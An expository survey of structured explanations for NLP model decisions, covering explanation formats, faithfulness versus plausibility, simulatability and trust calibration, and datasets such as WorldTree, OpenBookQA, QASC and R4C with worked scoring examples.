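# Structured explanations of NLP model decisions: graphs, symbolic rules and semi-structured text

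## Explanation formats and how they are judged

A structured explanation of a language model's decision has parts and links that must follow a fixed form, such as a graph of connected facts, a proof tree, an if-then rule or a sentence with slots to fill. The parts may still be in ordinary English. Because the form is fixed, a reader can know in advance, and a program can be written to expect, what kinds of parts will appear and how they may connect.

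Older systems in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language, used rules, decision trees and similar techniques that an engineer could read directly. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, trace the demand for explanations to the neural networks that followed, which often performed better but reached their answers through calculations that nobody could read as reasons. Researchers have since developed methods for producing explanations and gathered large collections of human-written explanations to train and test those methods.

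### Highlights, free text and structured explanations

In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 collections of explanations and divided the explanations into three classes. Highlights are the few words or sentences of the input that serve as the reason for a decision. Free-text explanations are justifications in unconstrained prose, which can include knowledge that the input lacks. They define structured explanations only loosely, as natural language that is not entirely free-form. Some structured collections contain chains of facts that lead from question to answer. Others contain semi-structured text, which is ordinary language that annotators had to write in set steps or join with a short list of permitted phrases. The WorldTree collections combine both in graphs of science facts.

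Highlights are poorly suited to some tasks. If a moderator labels a comment as free of personal attacks, the reason is the absence of attacks, which can't be highlighted. Free text can express that reason, but its quality is hard to control, and annotators tend to be vague or contradict one another. Wiegreffe and Marasović saw structure as a partial remedy, and thought that people's explanations for some tasks were already structured.

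Their main example was e-SNLI, which holds explanations for about 569,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair has a premise, a hypothesis and a label for how they relate. Entailment means that the hypothesis follows from the premise. NLP researchers usually accept that it does if a typical person reading the premise would infer the hypothesis, a looser standard than strict logic, which requires the hypothesis to be true in every case where the premise is true. Entailment need not hold in reverse. "A man is snowboarding" entails "a man is outside", but a man who is outside need not be snowboarding. The other two labels are contradiction and, for pairs where neither relation holds, neutral.

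The e-SNLI team considered formulaic explanations uninformative, so they compiled 56 templates to catch them and had annotators redo the matching explanations. The finished explanations still fell largely into 28 patterns, each tied to a label. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) gives typical examples: "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral, and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradiction. The paper attributes this regularity to the task and the sentence pairs, since the instructions had not required it. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that researchers should first run a pilot study of how people explain a task and, if the good explanations share a structure, build that structure into the annotation form.

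The inference is reasonable but not certain. The average e-SNLI annotator wrote 860 explanations, a figure Wiegreffe and Marasović themselves cite in another context, and anyone who writes that many will develop habits. The repetition could therefore come from the logic of the task or from annotator fatigue. Still, the template fits the label in a way that favors their interpretation, because "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" comes close to defining contradiction.

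### One answer in five formats

Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, were interested in questions that need a fact from a science book, such as "metals conduct electricity", together with everyday knowledge, such as "a suit of armor is made of metal". Suppose a model answers the question in their title with "yes". An explanation of that answer could take any of these forms:

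| Format | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Highlight | Can a **suit of armor conduct electricity**? |
| Free text | Armor is metal, and electric current passes easily through metal. |
| Linked facts | a suit of armor is made of metal → metals conduct electricity → yes |
| If-then rule | IF the question names a metal object AND asks whether it conducts electricity, THEN the answer is yes |
| Filled template | [A suit of armor] is made of [metal]. [Metal] can [conduct electricity]. Therefore [a suit of armor] can [conduct electricity]. |

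The word "metal" does not appear in the question, so no highlight can contain the fact the answer depends on. All the other formats include it.

The linked facts form a small directed graph. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. In a directed graph, each edge is an arrow that points one way. In the armor example, the nodes are the two facts and the answer, and the shared word "metal" justifies the arrow between the two facts. An explanation graph is a larger version of this, with facts or concepts as nodes and stated or detectable links leading from question to answer.

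Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, sorts explanations by the information they convey. By that measure, the highlight is only evidence, because it marks part of the input without showing how that part leads to the answer. The prose and the linked facts give what Tan calls a proximal mechanism, an account of how to get from the question to the answer that stops well short of first principles, such as why metals conduct. The rule is closest to a procedure, since a person could apply it without understanding anything about electricity.

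Structure makes an explanation easier to check piece by piece. A reader who doubts the answer can point to the one fact that seems wrong, and a program can verify that the same word fills both "metal" slots in the template. But an explanation can have the correct form and still be false, since the template would also pass the program's check with "wood" in both slots. Tan found a real case in e-SNLI, where the hypothesis was that some bikers are on a stone road. The explanation had the approved form, X implies Y, but it stated that spectators watching the bikers implied a bike competition, not that the road was stone.

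### Justifying an answer and explaining a model

Wiegreffe and Marasović describe explanations in NLP as answers to the question of why an input has a certain label. That wording covers both why the label is correct and why a model produced it. In the armor example, explaining why "yes" is correct means talking about metal. Explaining why the model output "yes" means describing its computation, which may not have used any information about metal.

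*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what social science can teach the field, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) illustrates the same distinction with a photograph of a skier. A justification would mention the snowy hill and the skis, while an introspective explanation would identify the region of the image that the network relied on.

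Nearly all the collections in Wiegreffe and Marasović's review consist of justifications. People produced over 90 percent of them, usually by explaining a label they took to be correct, without reference to any model. Even a neatly structured e-SNLI explanation therefore does not show how any particular network handles the sentence pair.

Tan also doubts that an annotator's explanation reliably describes the annotator's thinking. People can often predict an outcome without being able to explain it. Most drivers know that turning the key starts the car, for example, but few could explain how. Psychologists have also found that people's reports of their own mental processes can be badly wrong, as when someone gives legitimate reasons for an admissions decision that was influenced by race. Everyday explanations also leave out most of the deduction, because speakers do not start from axioms.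 Tan still considers incomplete explanations useful, but he objects to treating them as ground truth.

The order of prediction and explanation also matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes systems that predict and then explain from systems that explain and then predict. If a model predicts "yes" and then writes the sentence about metal, the sentence cannot have caused the answer. If the model writes the sentence first, the sentence could have caused the answer, but this is not guaranteed. Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, puts the explanation first. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and Arcuschin, 2026) argues that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and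 Srivastava, 2025) replies that critics too often mistake an incomplete account for a false one.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the "yes" about armor. A global explanation describes how the model behaves on all inputs, for instance as a list of rules that reproduces its answers to every science question. Of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues examined, 46 offered local explanations, partly because they chose to survey work that justifies predictions. A good local explanation may not apply to other inputs. For example, the rule about metal objects would not help predict the model's answer to a question about clouds.

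### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process by which the model reached its decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept running the two together, and a small invented case shows why that is a mistake:

A model answers "yes" to every question that contains the word "conduct". When asked whether a suit of armor can conduct electricity, it answers "yes, because armor is made of metal and metals conduct electricity".

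The explanation is true and would satisfy a physics teacher, but it is unfaithful, and the same model will answer "yes" about a wooden spoon. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome, worse than an odd-looking explanation that makes the judge cautious.

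Human approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model reasons, so they can only report whether the explanation sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out judging faithfulness by comparison with reference explanations (also called gold explanations), which are human-approved explanations against which researchers score a model's output. A faithful explanation of the wooden-spoon answer would be bad physics ("the question contains 'conduct'"), so it would lose points against a reference even though it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

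Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the model's computation, so the two will disagree on some input, and critics can nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which kinds of input. This is hard to measure because, as Sun points out, no one can observe a model's decision process directly. Every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies can produce different results for the same explanation.

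### Fidelity, simulatability and trust calibration

Some explanations can make predictions themselves, such as a list of if-then rules or a surrogate, which is a simpler model trained to imitate a complex one. Researchers can directly measure the fidelity of these explanations, which is how often they give the same output as the model they explain. If the rule "answer yes when the question contains 'conduct'" agrees with a model on 97 of 100 questions, its fidelity on that set is 97 percent. Fidelity doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are correct, so a rule with perfect fidelity repeats the model's mistakes.

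Some authors use "fidelity" as another word for faithfulness. This invites confusion, because matching outputs do not prove that two models reason the same way. Danilevsky and colleagues warn that a surrogate model may work completely differently from the original. Even if the two agree closely on ordinary questions, they may differ on unusual ones. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason alike. They say the field relies on this assumption, but they do not endorse it.

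A paragraph of prose cannot be run on new inputs, but a person who has read it can try to guess what the model will do. Simulatability is how well such a person predicts the model's output. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, use a version with altered questions. Participants see a yes/no question and the model's answer, then predict the model's answer to a variant of the question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The measure of the explanation's usefulness is the difference:

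gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The baseline matters because people can often guess a competent model's answer from their own knowledge, or by assuming that it will repeat its previous one. The gain can also be negative. Someone who reads that the model answered "yes" because armor is metal will predict "no" for the wooden spoon and be wrong. Unfaithful explanations like this one lead to wrong predictions, and Hong and Roth accept the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness. However, simulatability is an imperfect test of faithfulness, because it detects a false explanation only if the altered questions happen to expose it.

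Trust calibration is how closely people's acceptance of a model's answers tracks whether those answers are right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, distinguish it from raising trust. A prominent accuracy score may persuade people to accept more of a model's answers without helping them identify the wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, prefer the term reliance, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behavior that an experimenter can record. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Overall accuracy may not show whether a person can tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 90 times in 100, a person who accepts every answer also scores 90.

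Good calibration does not require faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words as important when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

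## WorldTree: explanation graphs assembled from stored facts

Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) built *WorldTree*, a collection of explanation graphs for 1,680 multiple-choice science questions from American exams for children aged about 8 to 11. They wanted training data for multi-hop inference, which means answering a question by combining several facts. Two facts are enough to explain why a suit of armor conducts electricity, but most school science questions need more. The average WorldTree explanation has 6.3 facts, while programs of the time rarely combined more than two.

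Like most such collections, WorldTree justifies correct answers and does not describe any model's reasoning.

### Building a graph

The team started with 2,201 questions that did not require reading a diagram. They dropped those that depended on spatial, mathematical or other specialized knowledge because these questions did not fit their format, which left 1,680.

The facts come from a store of 62 tables with 4,950 rows. Each table covers one kind of relation, such as what something is made of, what causes what, or how things change. Each row is one fact, and its columns separate the parts of the relation. In a table of changes, for example, separate columns can hold the process, the state before and the state after. Extra "filler" columns hold connecting words so that the row also reads as a sentence, such as "melting means changing from a solid into a liquid by adding heat energy". A program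 can therefore use the same fact as structured data or as text.

To explain an answer, an annotator worked out which concept the question tested, searched the store by keyword and selected facts. If a fact was missing, the annotator added it. Every selected fact had to share a word with the question, the answer or another selected fact, and these shared words are the edges of the graph. The annotation software drew them as colored lines, which made gaps easy to spot.

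Annotators also gave each sentence one of four roles. A central sentence states the concept the question tests. A grounding sentence connects a general term, such as "liquid", to something in the question, such as water. A background sentence adds related information that the inference does not need. A lexical glue sentence connects two wordings of the same idea and is included only because the graph requires shared words.

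One question is what occurs as the kinetic energy of water molecules increases, and the correct answer is that liquid water becomes water vapor. The explanation has seven sentences, which the table lists in the order of the argument. The table shows each link between two sentences once, in the row of the earlier sentence.

| Row | Role | Sentence | Shares words with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Central | As a molecule's kinetic energy increases, temperature will increase. | question (kinetic, energy, molecule, increase); row 2 (temperature, energy); row 3 (increase); row 4 (energy); row 6 (temperature); row 7 (molecule) |
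| 2 | Lexical glue | Temperature is a measure of heat energy. | question (energy); row 4 (heat, energy); row 6 (temperature) |
| 3 | Lexical glue | To add means to increase. | question (increase); row 4 (add) |
| 4 | Central | Boiling means changing from a liquid into a gas by adding heat energy. | question (energy); answer (liquid); row 5 (liquid); row 6 (gas) |
| 5 | Grounding | Water is a kind of liquid. | question (water); answer (liquid, water); row 6 (water) |
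| 6 | Grounding | Water is in the gas state, called water vapor, at temperatures above 100 degrees Celsius. | question (water); answer (water, vapor) |
| 7 | Background | Matter is made of molecules. | question (molecule) |

A person can read rows 1 to 6 as an argument. More kinetic energy means a higher temperature, and a higher temperature means more heat energy. If "increase" counts as "add", the definition of boiling applies. Rows 5 and 6 then replace "liquid" and "gas" in that definition with "water" and "water vapor". Row 7 is true and related to the question, but the argument works without it.

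The finished graph has eleven links between sentences, and some matter much more than others. The words "heat energy" link rows 2 and 4, and this link supports a step of the argument. The graph shows the link between rows 1 and 4 in the same way, but they share only the word "energy". Row 1 is about kinetic energy and row 4 is about heat energy, so that link is close to a coincidence.

Every explanation then went through four review passes. The original annotator did the first two, a second annotator checked for completeness and for consistency with existing explanations, and the original annotator made the suggested changes. After roughly 60 hours of training, annotators took 5 to 10 minutes to write each question's explanation and about 5 more to review it. Jansen and colleagues relied on this review for consistency because a standard agreement score is hard to define when two annotators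 can choose different facts, or different wordings of one fact, and both be right.

### How much to explain

How detailed an explanation should be depends on what the reader already knows. Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which characteristic would best help a tree survive the heat of a forest fire. The answer is thick bark. A teacher may only need a reminder that bark is a protective covering. A fourth-grader may also need to hear that thicker objects resist damage better, and a five-year-old may need the further facts that fire harms trees and that protecting something means preventing harm. An explanation from first principles would add that protecting a living thing helps it survive.

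The team aimed for a level of detail between an explanation for a five-year-old and one from first principles. They wanted the facts written out because a program may lack the everyday knowledge people use to fill gaps, but listing every assumption would have been too laborious.

The result can be tedious to read. The longest explanation in the 2018 corpus has 21 facts, and D'Souza, Mulang' and Auer (2021) print it in full in *Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions*. In the question, a student boils 200 milliliters of water in a pot and finds 180 left, and the student must say what happened to the rest. The answer is that it turned into water vapor. Most adults would be satisfied with the single fact that boiling turns a liquid into a gas, but the explanation includes facts such as that a burner is part of a stove and that being on something means touching it.

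### Reuse and growth

Annotators were told to reuse existing rows where they could. On average, a row appears in 2.9 explanations, and the row "an animal is a kind of organism" appears in 89. Because explanations share rows, a program might explain a new question by editing the explanations of similar ones. This works only if the corpus is large enough to contain a similar explanation for most questions.

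Jansen and colleagues estimated how many explained questions a method would need by repeatedly drawing random subsets of their questions and checking how often a question's explanation shared rows with at least one other. If a method can work from one shared row, about 500 explained questions should be enough to handle 80 percent of questions. A method that needs two shared rows would require about 2,500. One that needs three or more would require at least 20,000, because overlap grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. At 15 minutes each, 20,000 explanations would take about 5,000 hours.

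The last figure is an extrapolation to about twelve times the size of the corpus, so it is better treated as a warning about the effort required than as a measurement. Another of the paper's extrapolations, that elementary science exams would need about 6,000 facts, already looks low. Two years later, *WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020) estimated between 14,000 and 25,000, although some of the difference comes from the addition of middle-school questions.

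Version 2 took about 1,000 more hours of annotation. It covers exams up to ninth grade and draws on 9,216 facts in 66 tables. The team dropped the background role. The average explanation has 5.6 facts, of which 2.4 are central, 1.6 are grounding and 1.3 are lexical glue.

Published figures for the number of questions differ. Xie and colleagues report 5,114, and Wiegreffe and Marasović's review lists 5,100. The project's download page, the University of Arizona's *Explanation Bank*, lists about 4,400 questions and describes the set of 5,100 explanations as a raw version, with duplicate questions included to study agreement between annotators. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) also counts about 4,400. There are therefore about 4,400 distinct questions, and 5,114 is the number of explanations before the removal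 of duplicates.

### Recurring patterns

The new version also came with 344 inference patterns, which are templates for explaining a whole topic, such as changes of state or pollination. To make one, an annotator chose a few starting facts and collected the explanations that contained them. The annotator then added any other facts from those explanations that they judged to belong to the topic, and repeated the search with the larger set. An average pattern has 11 slots for facts and 26 constraints on how the facts must match.

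These constraints are more informative than the edges of an ordinary WorldTree graph. An ordinary graph would link the fact that ice is water in its solid state to the definitions of both melting (a change from solid to liquid) and freezing (a change from liquid to solid), because all three contain the word "solid". The pattern for changes of state requires the substance's current state to match the state *before* the change, so for ice it allows melting but not freezing. It can check this because the tables keep "before" and "after" in separate columns.

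In *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, Valentino and Freitas (2022) connect the repetition in WorldTree to a theory of the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Kitcher holds that we explain an event by fitting it into a pattern of argument that also covers many apparently unrelated events. The pattern contains blanks that each event fills differently. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, explains the motion of both planets and falling objects.

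Their analysis found a similar pattern in the corpus, where a small number of central sentences recur often. The most common, a definition of boiling, appears in 33 explanations. The most reused central sentences also tend to resemble their questions least, which Valentino and Freitas take as a sign that these sentences state general principles. Grounding sentences connect the principle to the case, mostly by naming a category. For example, "metal is a kind of material" is linked 14 times to the principle that an object has the properties of the material it is made of. The same two sentences would help explain the suit of armor.

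Valentino and Freitas conclude that such patterns emerge even when nobody deliberately builds them in. WorldTree is weak evidence for this, since its annotators had to reuse facts where possible and their software showed them earlier explanations of similar questions. The inverse relation between reuse and resemblance is also partly unavoidable, because a sentence used for many different questions can't closely resemble all of them. The analysis is more convincing as a description of WorldTree explanations, which move from a particular thing to its category and then apply a principle about the category.

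### Regenerating an explanation

*TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration* (Jansen and Ustalov, 2019) describes a competition based on the first version of WorldTree. A system receives a question and its correct answer, and must rank every fact in the store by how likely it is to belong to the reference explanation. Ranking is easier than assembling a complete explanation, and it makes very different methods directly comparable.

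The score is mean average precision (MAP), the mean of the average precision over all questions. For each fact in the ranked list that belongs to the reference explanation, precision is the share of facts ranked at or above it that also belong to the reference. A question's average precision is the mean of these values. A perfect system scores 1.

Xie and colleagues give an example from version 2. As a meteor passes through the atmosphere, it compresses the air in front of it, and the question asks what happens to the meteor. The answer is that its temperature increases. The reference explanation has five facts, and a simple word-matching system ranked them as follows:

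| Reference facts found so far | Rank | Precision at that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.000 |
| 2 | 7 | 2/7 = 0.286 |
| 3 | 137 | 3/137 = 0.022 |
| 4 | 215 | 4/215 = 0.019 |
| 5 | 8,650 | 5/8,650 = 0.001 |

average precision = (1.000 + 0.286 + 0.022 + 0.019 + 0.001) / 5 ≈ 0.27

Three quarters of this score comes from the first fact, which largely restates the question. The principle that explains the answer, that compressing a gas raises its temperature, ranked no higher than 137th. Moving the last fact from 8,650th place to 1,000th would barely change the score.

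In the 2019 competition, a word-matching baseline scored 0.30. The winning team combined two rankers based on BERT, a language model from Google, and scored 0.56. Jansen and Ustalov separated the facts by how many content words they shared with the question or answer. The winning system scored 0.68 on facts with two or more shared words, 0.48 on facts with one, and 0.31 on facts with none, where the baseline scored zero.

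Facts that share no words with the question or answer best test a system's ability to combine information. For example, one question is why recycling newspapers is good for the environment, and the answer is that it helps conserve resources. The fact "trees are a source of paper" shares no words with either, but a system can find it through other facts, such as that a newspaper is made of paper and that trees are a kind of resource.

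MAP leaves out much of what makes an explanation. D'Souza and colleagues describe the goal as putting the relevant facts in logical order, but swapping two reference facts doesn't change the score. The system also doesn't have to decide where the explanation ends or how its facts connect, and it can lose points for a good fact that the annotator didn't choose. When Jansen and Ustalov checked the top-ranked facts for 14 questions by hand, they judged between 12 and 27 percent to be highly relevant but missing from the reference explanations. Science teachers who later re-rated the facts for version 2 found many more such facts.

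A high score is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jansen and Ustalov hope that users will be able to inspect a system's reasoning by reading the facts it combined, which would work only if the system reached its answer by combining those facts. In the regeneration task, the system starts with the correct answer. They also note that language models could already answer about 90 percent of the elementary questions without producing such explanations, so a fact-ranker attached to one of those models would only be justifying the model's answers.

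### Semantic drift and the meaning of an edge

Word matching often retrieves irrelevant facts. In another example from the competition, a student leaves an ice cube in the sun and must name the process that turned it into water. The baseline ranked only three of the eleven reference facts in its top twenty. The rest of the top twenty included "plate tectonics is a kind of process", which shares a word with the question, and the melting point of iron, which shares a word with the answer, "melting".

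Each further step adds another chance of this kind of mistake. Researchers call it semantic drift when a chain of facts moves off topic even though every link looks reasonable. One cause is words with two meanings, as when a program checking whether apples are fruit picks up a fact about Apple computers. Drift also happens when the word keeps its meaning. "A tree is a kind of living thing" and "trees require sunlight to survive" are both about trees, but together they contribute almost nothing to the question about forest fires. Systems of the period typically improved a little when they combined two facts, sometimes a little more with three, and got worse with more than that.

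Jansen (2018), in *Multi-hop Inference for Sentence-level TextGraphs*, measured how often shared words lead somewhere useful. He took 14 exam questions and looked for pairs of sentences in which one shared a word with the question, the other shared a word with the answer, and the two were joined by a further word of their own. Drawing on 9,784 ratings of how much a sentence would contribute to an explanation, he calculated how often both sentences were highly useful:

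| Source of the sentences | Pairs in which both were highly useful |
|---|---|
| Sentences written to explain exam questions | 13.4% |
| Two exam study guides | 3.0% |
| Simple Wikipedia | 0.04% |

Requiring two joining words instead of one raised the study-guide figure to 12.5 percent. These are chance rates, and a system that uses other clues can do better. Still, even among sentences that people wrote for explanations, a word-overlap edge usually joined at least one sentence that was not highly useful.

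In WorldTree itself, a person chose every sentence, so the facts are nearly always relevant, but an edge shows only that two sentences share a term. It does not show which sentence supports the other, whether the two must be combined with a third, or whether anything follows from them. In the water vapor example, the reader has to work out the order of the argument and notice that none of the seven sentences establishes that the water gets hot enough to boil. This gap matters because cold water can gain kinetic energy while remaining liquid.

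Such gaps are common. Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, translated a sample of 100 WorldTree explanations into formal logic and found that the answer did not follow in 61 percent of them. In 39 percent of the sample, the explanation lacked a reasonable premise that would have made the argument valid. Another 6 percent contained a logical error, and in the remaining 16 percent the researchers could find no argument to repair.

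One of the incomplete explanations is for a question about which trait of bean plants is unaffected by changes in the environment. The answer is seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is an inherited characteristic, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. The answer follows only if the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics. The researchers were willing to read the last statement that way, but they found a second gap. The question is about changes in the environment, while the explanation is about the environment itself, and nothing connects the two.

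Most readers would accept the bean explanation, and it may well pass the looser standard of entailment that NLP researchers usually apply. The 61 percent figure therefore overstates how many WorldTree explanations would fail to convince a person. The judgments were also difficult, and the two annotators agreed on only 70 percent of the WorldTree cases both examined. The 16 percent with no discernible argument are harder to excuse, because those explanations had passed the same reviews and met the same shared-word requirement as the rest. EntailmentBank, a later collection built from WorldTree facts, replaces the shared-word links with steps in which each conclusion must follow from the facts beneath it.

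## OpenBookQA, short fact chains and the limits of one reference explanation

To build the question collection OpenBookQA, Mihaylov and colleagues started with 2,287 facts that WorldTree's annotators had marked as central and kept the 1,326 that seemed general enough to apply to many situations. These facts are the "open book", and the 5,957 multiple-choice questions resemble an exam in which students may consult a textbook. The book supplies only part of what a student needs, so it includes the fact that metal conducts heat, for example, but not that a steel spoon is metal.

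### One fact per question

To write a question, a crowd worker looked at a random fact from the book, thought of a second fact that most people know, and combined the two into a new statement. The worker then turned the statement into a question with one right answer and three wrong ones. Two simple programs tried to answer it, one by searching text for matching sentences and the other by word association, and the worker had to revise the question until both failed. Five other workers then answered it, and Mihaylov and colleagues kept it only if at least four were right, which eliminated 2,183 of the 8,140 questions.

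OpenBookQA supplies the book fact behind a question but no graph, so nothing shows how the fact leads to the answer. The workers wrote down their second facts, but many were incomplete or barely related to the question. Mihaylov and colleagues released them as optional extra data and warned against treating them as references. They call the book fact a partial explanation, but in a sample of 100 questions, 21 didn't need it at all. One asks what clouds look like on a rainy day (gray), and the worker had based it on the fact that clouds produce rain.

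The original experiments, from 2018, compared models that received different amounts of help. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer choices only | 50.2% |
| Question and choices | 50.2% |
| Question, choices and book fact | 55.8% |
| Question, choices, book fact and the worker's second fact | 76.9% |
| *People, for comparison* | *91.7%* |

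The first row comes from a model that never saw the question and picked the choice least similar to the other three. This worked because people who invent wrong answers tend to make them alike. If such a model picks the steel spoon, the fact about metal justifies the answer but played no part in the model's choice. The large gain from the second fact is also hard to interpret, since the worker who wrote that fact already had the answer in mind.

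Models have since passed the human score. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) lists scores of 97.0 percent for the April 2024 version of GPT-4, 96.6 percent for GPT-4o and 95.6 percent for Claude 3 Opus. OpenBookQA therefore has little room left to measure progress in answering. It never measured explanation, because it scores models only on whether they choose the right option.

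### Chains of two facts

QASC, a collection of 9,980 science questions with eight choices each, records both facts. Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *QASC*, give the example of a question about what people can harness the differential heating of air for. The answer is electricity production, and the two facts are that differential heating of air produces wind and that wind is used for producing electricity. The chain has this form:

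produces(heating, wind) AND used for(wind, electricity) → harnessed for(heating, electricity)

The question doesn't mention wind, so a system has to find the connecting idea itself. Each worker started with one of 928 good-quality facts and searched 17 million sentences, mostly from the web, for a second fact to combine with it. The worker then wrote a conclusion, and software checked that the conclusion left out at least one concept connecting the two facts. Khot and colleagues stopped at two facts partly to avoid the semantic drift that affects longer chains. They acknowledged that pairs other than the recorded one could also answer the question.

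Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, collected judgments on alternative pairs of facts. For each QASC question, a program used word overlap to find up to ten candidate chains, for a total of 98,780. Three crowd workers per chain then judged whether it was a reasonable argument for the correct answer. About 26 percent of the chains in the resulting collection, eQASC, are valid, or 2.6 per question. Many of the others share words without supporting the answer. For example, one chain for the answer that sponges eat krill and plankton combines the facts that whales eat these tiny animals and that sponges contain microscopic animals.

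The workers often disagreed. Any two of them gave the same verdict 74 percent of the time, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, was 0.37, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Jhamtani and Clark counted a chain as invalid if it had no majority verdict.

They also replaced repeated phrases with letters to show the pattern of each argument, which makes some weak arguments easier to see. One such pattern is "X contains Y, and Z are in X, therefore Z are in Y". People may accept that proteins are in cell nuclei because cells contain nuclei and proteins are in cells, but they reject that particulates are in ozone because smog contains ozone and particulates are in smog. The pattern is invalid in both cases, and the obvious difference is that the first conclusion is true. Judges who already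 know the right answer may therefore rate an argument for it too generously.

One of the paper's baselines comes close to measuring which chain influenced a model. The researchers ranked chains by how much each one increased a BERT-based question-answering model's confidence in the correct answer. They then measured how often a valid chain ranked above an invalid one (AUROC, where chance is 0.5). The influence ranking scored 0.51, simple word matching scored 0.74, and a classifier trained on the workers' verdicts scored 0.87. A chain's influence on this model was therefore almost unrelated to whether people found the chain reasonable. This is only one small model and one way of measuring influence, but it is a concrete example of how faithfulness and plausibility can differ.

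None of the candidate chains was valid for 24 percent of questions. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) compares the remaining 76 percent with the 90 percent accuracy that systems had reached on QASC, and concludes that explaining these answers is harder than finding them. The comparison is weak because the 76 percent reflects the limits of the word-overlap search, while QASC's design ensures that a valid chain exists somewhere in the collection. When Jhamtani and Clark added QASC's own chain to the candidates, one version of their classifier ranked a valid chain first for 82 percent of questions, up from 54 percent.

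They also tried to fill the gap in OpenBookQA by taking the top two chains for each test question. Only 9.5 percent of the 998 chains were valid, and for some questions the sentence collection may not contain a valid chain.

### Three references and a best match

The same problem arises when people write explanations from scratch. For *R4C*, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) asked three workers to explain the answer to each of 4,588 questions from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions require combining information from Wikipedia articles. Each explanation, called a derivation, is a set of steps, and each step names two things and the relation between them, such as "Malfunkshun / is / a rock band". Steps are more precise than whole sentences. For example, the Wikipedia sentence behind this step also says that the band made an album, which is irrelevant to the question.

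To score a system's derivation, a program pairs its steps with the steps of a reference, using each step at most once. Every pair gets a similarity between 0 and 1 based on spelling, and the program keeps the pairing with the highest total. It repeats this for all three references and uses the best one. Inoue and colleagues give an example in which a system produces three steps, the reference has five, and the best pairing has similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8:

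precision = (0.1 + 1.0 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.63

recall = (0.1 + 1.0 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.38

The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which here is about 0.48.

Inoue and colleagues tested the method on derivations that qualified workers had written for 100 questions. These derivations scored 69.0 out of 100 against one reference, 73.2 against two and 75.6 against three. A system that explained as well as these workers would therefore lose almost a third of the points with one reference and about a quarter with three.

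Much of the remaining loss comes from wording, since workers wrote "is in", "is a town in" and "is located in" for the same relation. Comparing spelling can also rate phrases with opposite meanings as more similar than phrases with the same meaning. If similarity is the share of the longer phrase that needs no editing, "is in" and "is located in" score 0.38, while "is a member of" and "is not a member of" score 0.78.

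R4C requires more than the right answer, and Inoue and colleagues present it as a test of a system's internal reasoning. However, an explanation that closely matches a human reference is not necessarily faithful to that reasoning.

### What science teachers found missing

WorldTree explanations are longer than these chains, which leaves more room for valid alternatives. In a 2021 study, Jansen and colleagues tried to measure how much a single reference explanation leaves out. Rating all 9,000 or so facts for each of 4,400 questions would have taken about 40 million judgments, so they used two language models to select the most promising facts and added any reference facts the models had not selected. This left about 29 facts to rate per question, or 126,000 question-fact pairs in all.

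Three science teachers, each with at least eight years' experience, spent several months on the ratings, and two of them rated every fact. They used a scale of 0 (irrelevant), 1 (extra detail), 2 (important) and 3 (core). For a question about how sulfur pollution leads to acid rain, they gave a 3 to the fact that burning fossil fuels releases sulfur dioxide and a 1 to the fact that coal is a fossil fuel.

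The teachers considered 98.5 percent of the reference facts relevant. They also found 80,600 relevant facts that were missing from the references, about 18 per question. Of these, 43,600 were important or core.

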